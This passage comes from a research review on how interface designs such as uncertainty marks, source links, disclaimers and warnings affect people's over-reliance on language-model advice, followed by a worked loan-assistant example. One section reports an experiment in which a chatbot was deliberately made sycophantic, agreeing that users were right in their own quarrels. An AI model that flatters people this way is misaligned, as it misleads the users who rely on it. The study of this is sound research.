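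In a second experiment, all 120 people used a language model, and some saw colour-coded measurements in its answers. Red marked numbers that the model had generated with a probability of 50% or less. In one version, green marked the other numbers.

| Marking | Correct choice on the pair with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

Accuracy on the routine pairs was high with or without colour, so the marks did not lead people to reject right answers. People took somewhat longer with colour because they asked again when they saw red. They rated the tool slightly lower with colour, but the difference was not significant.

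This is one of the largest benefits from any of these changes, though it rests on one decision per person. By a rough calculation from the published test, the gain from red and green marks could be anywhere from 11 to 53 percentage points. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the last pair. The red marks therefore appeared where the errors were, and asking again produced the right figure.

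Highlighting did less to reduce over-reliance in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time. One group saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a disclaimer or with the model's less certain words highlighted, or saw only the reasoning, without the final answer.

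The table gives RAIR (switching to right advice) and RSR (resisting wrong advice) for the logic questions. A sum of 1 again means that people could not tell the two kinds of advice apart. (Here RSR also covers people whose own answer was wrong in a different way.)

| Version of the advice | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.27 |
| Highlighted words | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
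| Answer left implied | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.21 |

Highlighting made people resist more wrong advice, but it seems to have increased their resistance to right advice by almost as much. Highlighted advice also took longer to read, and people rated it less accurate and less helpful. Leaving the answer implied had similar effects on the logic questions. In the jar task, where people had to finish the calculation themselves, it nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, and many ignored good advice.

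One experiment used red to mark figures that someone can look up, such as a car's cargo space. The other highlighted words in a logical argument. A highlight there shows only that the model might have chosen another word, which is little help in judging whether the argument is sound. Bo and colleagues' participants also had nowhere to check the answers.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared a wider range of supports in a study of 108 people choosing meals for diabetics. Before any support appeared, people told good advice from bad no better than chance. They gave up 94 of 203 right answers (46%) when the AI wrongly disagreed, and corrected 200 of 481 wrong answers (42%) when the AI was right.

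Each person then saw one of six supports, including text, a visual explanation, the AI's confidence level and questions to prompt reflection. Confidence levels significantly improved accuracy. But only 18 people tried each support, and the reporting is inconsistent. In the text, the AI's questions lowered trust, but in the table of ratings those figures are listed for a chart of past performance. The discussion also contradicts itself on whether the questions improved people's reliance or made it worse. The benefit of confidence levels is the most consistent finding, but in Cao and colleagues' skin cancer experiment no numerical format reduced over-reliance.

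### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

Source links let people check a model's answers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people, who each answered eight difficult two-option questions. A fictional model, again called Theta, answered half of the questions correctly. Each of its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

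| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 58 s |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 64 s |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 79 s |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 82 s |

(People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the top two rows because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Showing sources alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6, but people took about 20 seconds longer per question. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers almost back to its original level. This matters for chatbots because they explain their answers by default.

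It is less clear how the sources helped, since 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. The difference may be because more careful people click more, and most of those who clicked still got the question wrong. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. A link to a loosely related page could do harm, as some of CORA's citations may have done.

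People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when Theta's explanation contradicted itself. They accepted 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. One contradictory explanation put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, but their experiment did not test this.

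*PaperTrail* (2026) breaks a language model's answer about research papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. People who used it trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on it less. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including that learning the interface may have left people less time to edit the text they were writing. Showing more evidence therefore also demands more of people's attention.

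### Standing disclaimers

A permanent line such as "AI can make mistakes" is the easiest change to make, but the evidence that it works is weak. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a reminder to verify the advice was the only change that significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice (p = 0.04), and it added little reading time. The improvement appeared only on the logic questions, though, and the researchers tested so many outcomes that one such result could easily be chance. The researchers also expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that appears every time.

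*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites an experiment in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, argues that disclaimers can create overconfidence.

The largest test concerned flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A control group saw no banner above the chat. A second group saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, a third group's banner added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's included both statements and also mentioned harm to relationships.

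The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not detectably change how far people thought they were in the right, or their willingness to apologise and make amends. The results do not rule out a small effect, with the strongest warning reducing people's sense of being right by up to 0.2 standard deviations. These outcomes were stated feelings and intentions, not actions.

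Labelling a chatbot as AI probably fails because people already know what it is. In an experiment with 1,500 people, described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of those who saw no label recognised that they had been talking to a chatbot. The paper reports that a notice disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce persuasion. Warnings about errors may also work better when they are specific. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites research on three kinds of task in which describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people verify errors and rely on the system more appropriately. By that logic, "this model overstates the risk for people with short credit histories" should help a loan officer more than "this model can make mistakes".

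### Removing human-like wording

Designers could also make a chatbot sound less like a person. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) asked 350 people in the US to highlight the human-like phrases in language models' replies and rewrite the replies to sound less human. The rewrites give designers a list of possible changes, but the study did not test whether people rely less on the rewritten replies.

Other experiments suggest that the effect will depend on which words are removed. Removing the praise and emojis that Yazan and colleagues tested may reduce over-reliance, but would probably also lower agreement with correct answers. Removing the word "I" from hedges could be a mistake, since first-person hedges reduced over-reliance at least as clearly as impersonal ones.

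### The case for keeping conversation

Conversational tools save people time and effort, and a safer interface only helps if people are willing to use it. In Spatharioti and colleagues' study, participants took an average of 1.6 minutes per pair of cars with the language model and 3.4 minutes with the search engine. They rated the experience 4.41 out of 5 with the model and 3.10 with the search engine. If one comparison in ten were like the difficult one, users of the model would lose about 5 percentage points of accuracy overall while taking about half as long. Many shoppers would accept that loss of accuracy to save time, but few hospitals should.

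The tool in that experiment answered each query without access to earlier ones, so its advantage came from giving direct answers in sentences. Evidence that fuller conversation helps comes from TalkToModel, which succeeded with healthcare workers, and from the factory experiment, where the chatbot lowered managers' workload and seemed to help the least data-literate managers most.

Easier access does not guarantee better decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used leading language models to work out what was wrong with a patient and where to seek care. They did no better than people using their usual resources, although the models did well on their own. The problem was partly in how people and models interacted.

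These results favour using conversation to find and explain information, while keeping the verdict and its evidence where people can see them.

### A loan assistant, worked through

Suppose a lender's model estimates that an applicant has a 70% risk of default. The loan officer first sees only the application, decides to approve it because the applicant has a steady income, and records that reason. A table then shows the model's score beside the facts the model used. One row reads "credit history: 0 years (not supplied)".

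The officer types, "What would the risk be with five years of history?" The system runs the model with that change and reports 35%, with a link to the row it changed. The officer then asks whether the applicant might be hiding old debts. The data contains nothing about that, so the chatbot marks its reply as unsupported. The officer finds out that the applicant recently moved from abroad, obtains a foreign credit record and keeps the approval. If the chatbot had only stated that a thin credit history made default likely, the officer might never have learned that the history was missing.

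Each feature has some support, but often from a quite different task.

| Feature | Closest result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Officer decides first | Forcing designs cut acceptance of wrong ingredients from 64% to 48% (Buçinca and colleagues) | Whether deciding first beats the other forcing designs |
| Score and inputs stay in a table | Adding a heat map to prose helped clinicians reject wrong X-ray findings | No direct test of a table beside a chat in these experiments |
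| Chat runs queries on the model | More correct answers about the model with TalkToModel | Whether users catch wrong predictions |
| Marks on uncertain claims | Correct choices rose from 26% to 53–58% (Spatharioti and colleagues) | What happens when the marks miss errors |
| Claims link to their evidence | Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 10 points (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | Whether links to loan data work like links to web pages |
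| Neutral tone | Less agreement with wrong answers than with a warm tone | Agreement with right answers may fall too |

The table of inputs is the least tested feature and may not help by itself, since the dashboard users in He and colleagues' study also saw the applicant's details. The features could also interfere with one another, as explanations did with sources. A lender would have to compare the whole design with a plain table and an ordinary chatbot, using many applications that the model is known to get wrong.

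The lender could reduce the burden on officers by asking for a first verdict only on applications that are close to the threshold or have missing data. For experienced officers, it might flag the missing history instead of showing a score, as in the chess experiment. Poulidis and colleagues argue that explicit recommendations suit urgent decisions, provided they are reliable, so a triage assistant should warn the nurse of a possible heart attack at once. For less urgent patients, it could ask for the nurse's view first.

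### What the law requires and what developers promise

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override its output. The Act counts judging people's creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients among high-risk uses, so both versions of the assistant would fall under the article.

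The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a lender should confirm which date is in force before making plans.

Article 14 does not prescribe a particular interface. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warnings can change what people think of a chatbot without detectably changing its influence on them. A provider might argue that a warning banner makes people aware of automation bias, even if the banner does not reduce the chatbot's influence. Awareness is therefore a weak test of whether oversight works. Article 50 of the Act requires even less, mainly that people know when they are dealing with AI.

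Disclaimers may not protect the company either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks outcomes in its 2025 versions from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An October 2025 revision added that the assistant should avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for a piece of code without wanting to learn how to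 write it, but says Claude should not foster reliance that is against the person's interests.

These are aims for the model's behaviour, and leading models still often guess when they should say they don't know. The documents leave most of the interface to the businesses that build on the models. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, a lender would still have to decide whether its officers see the score before or after forming their own view.
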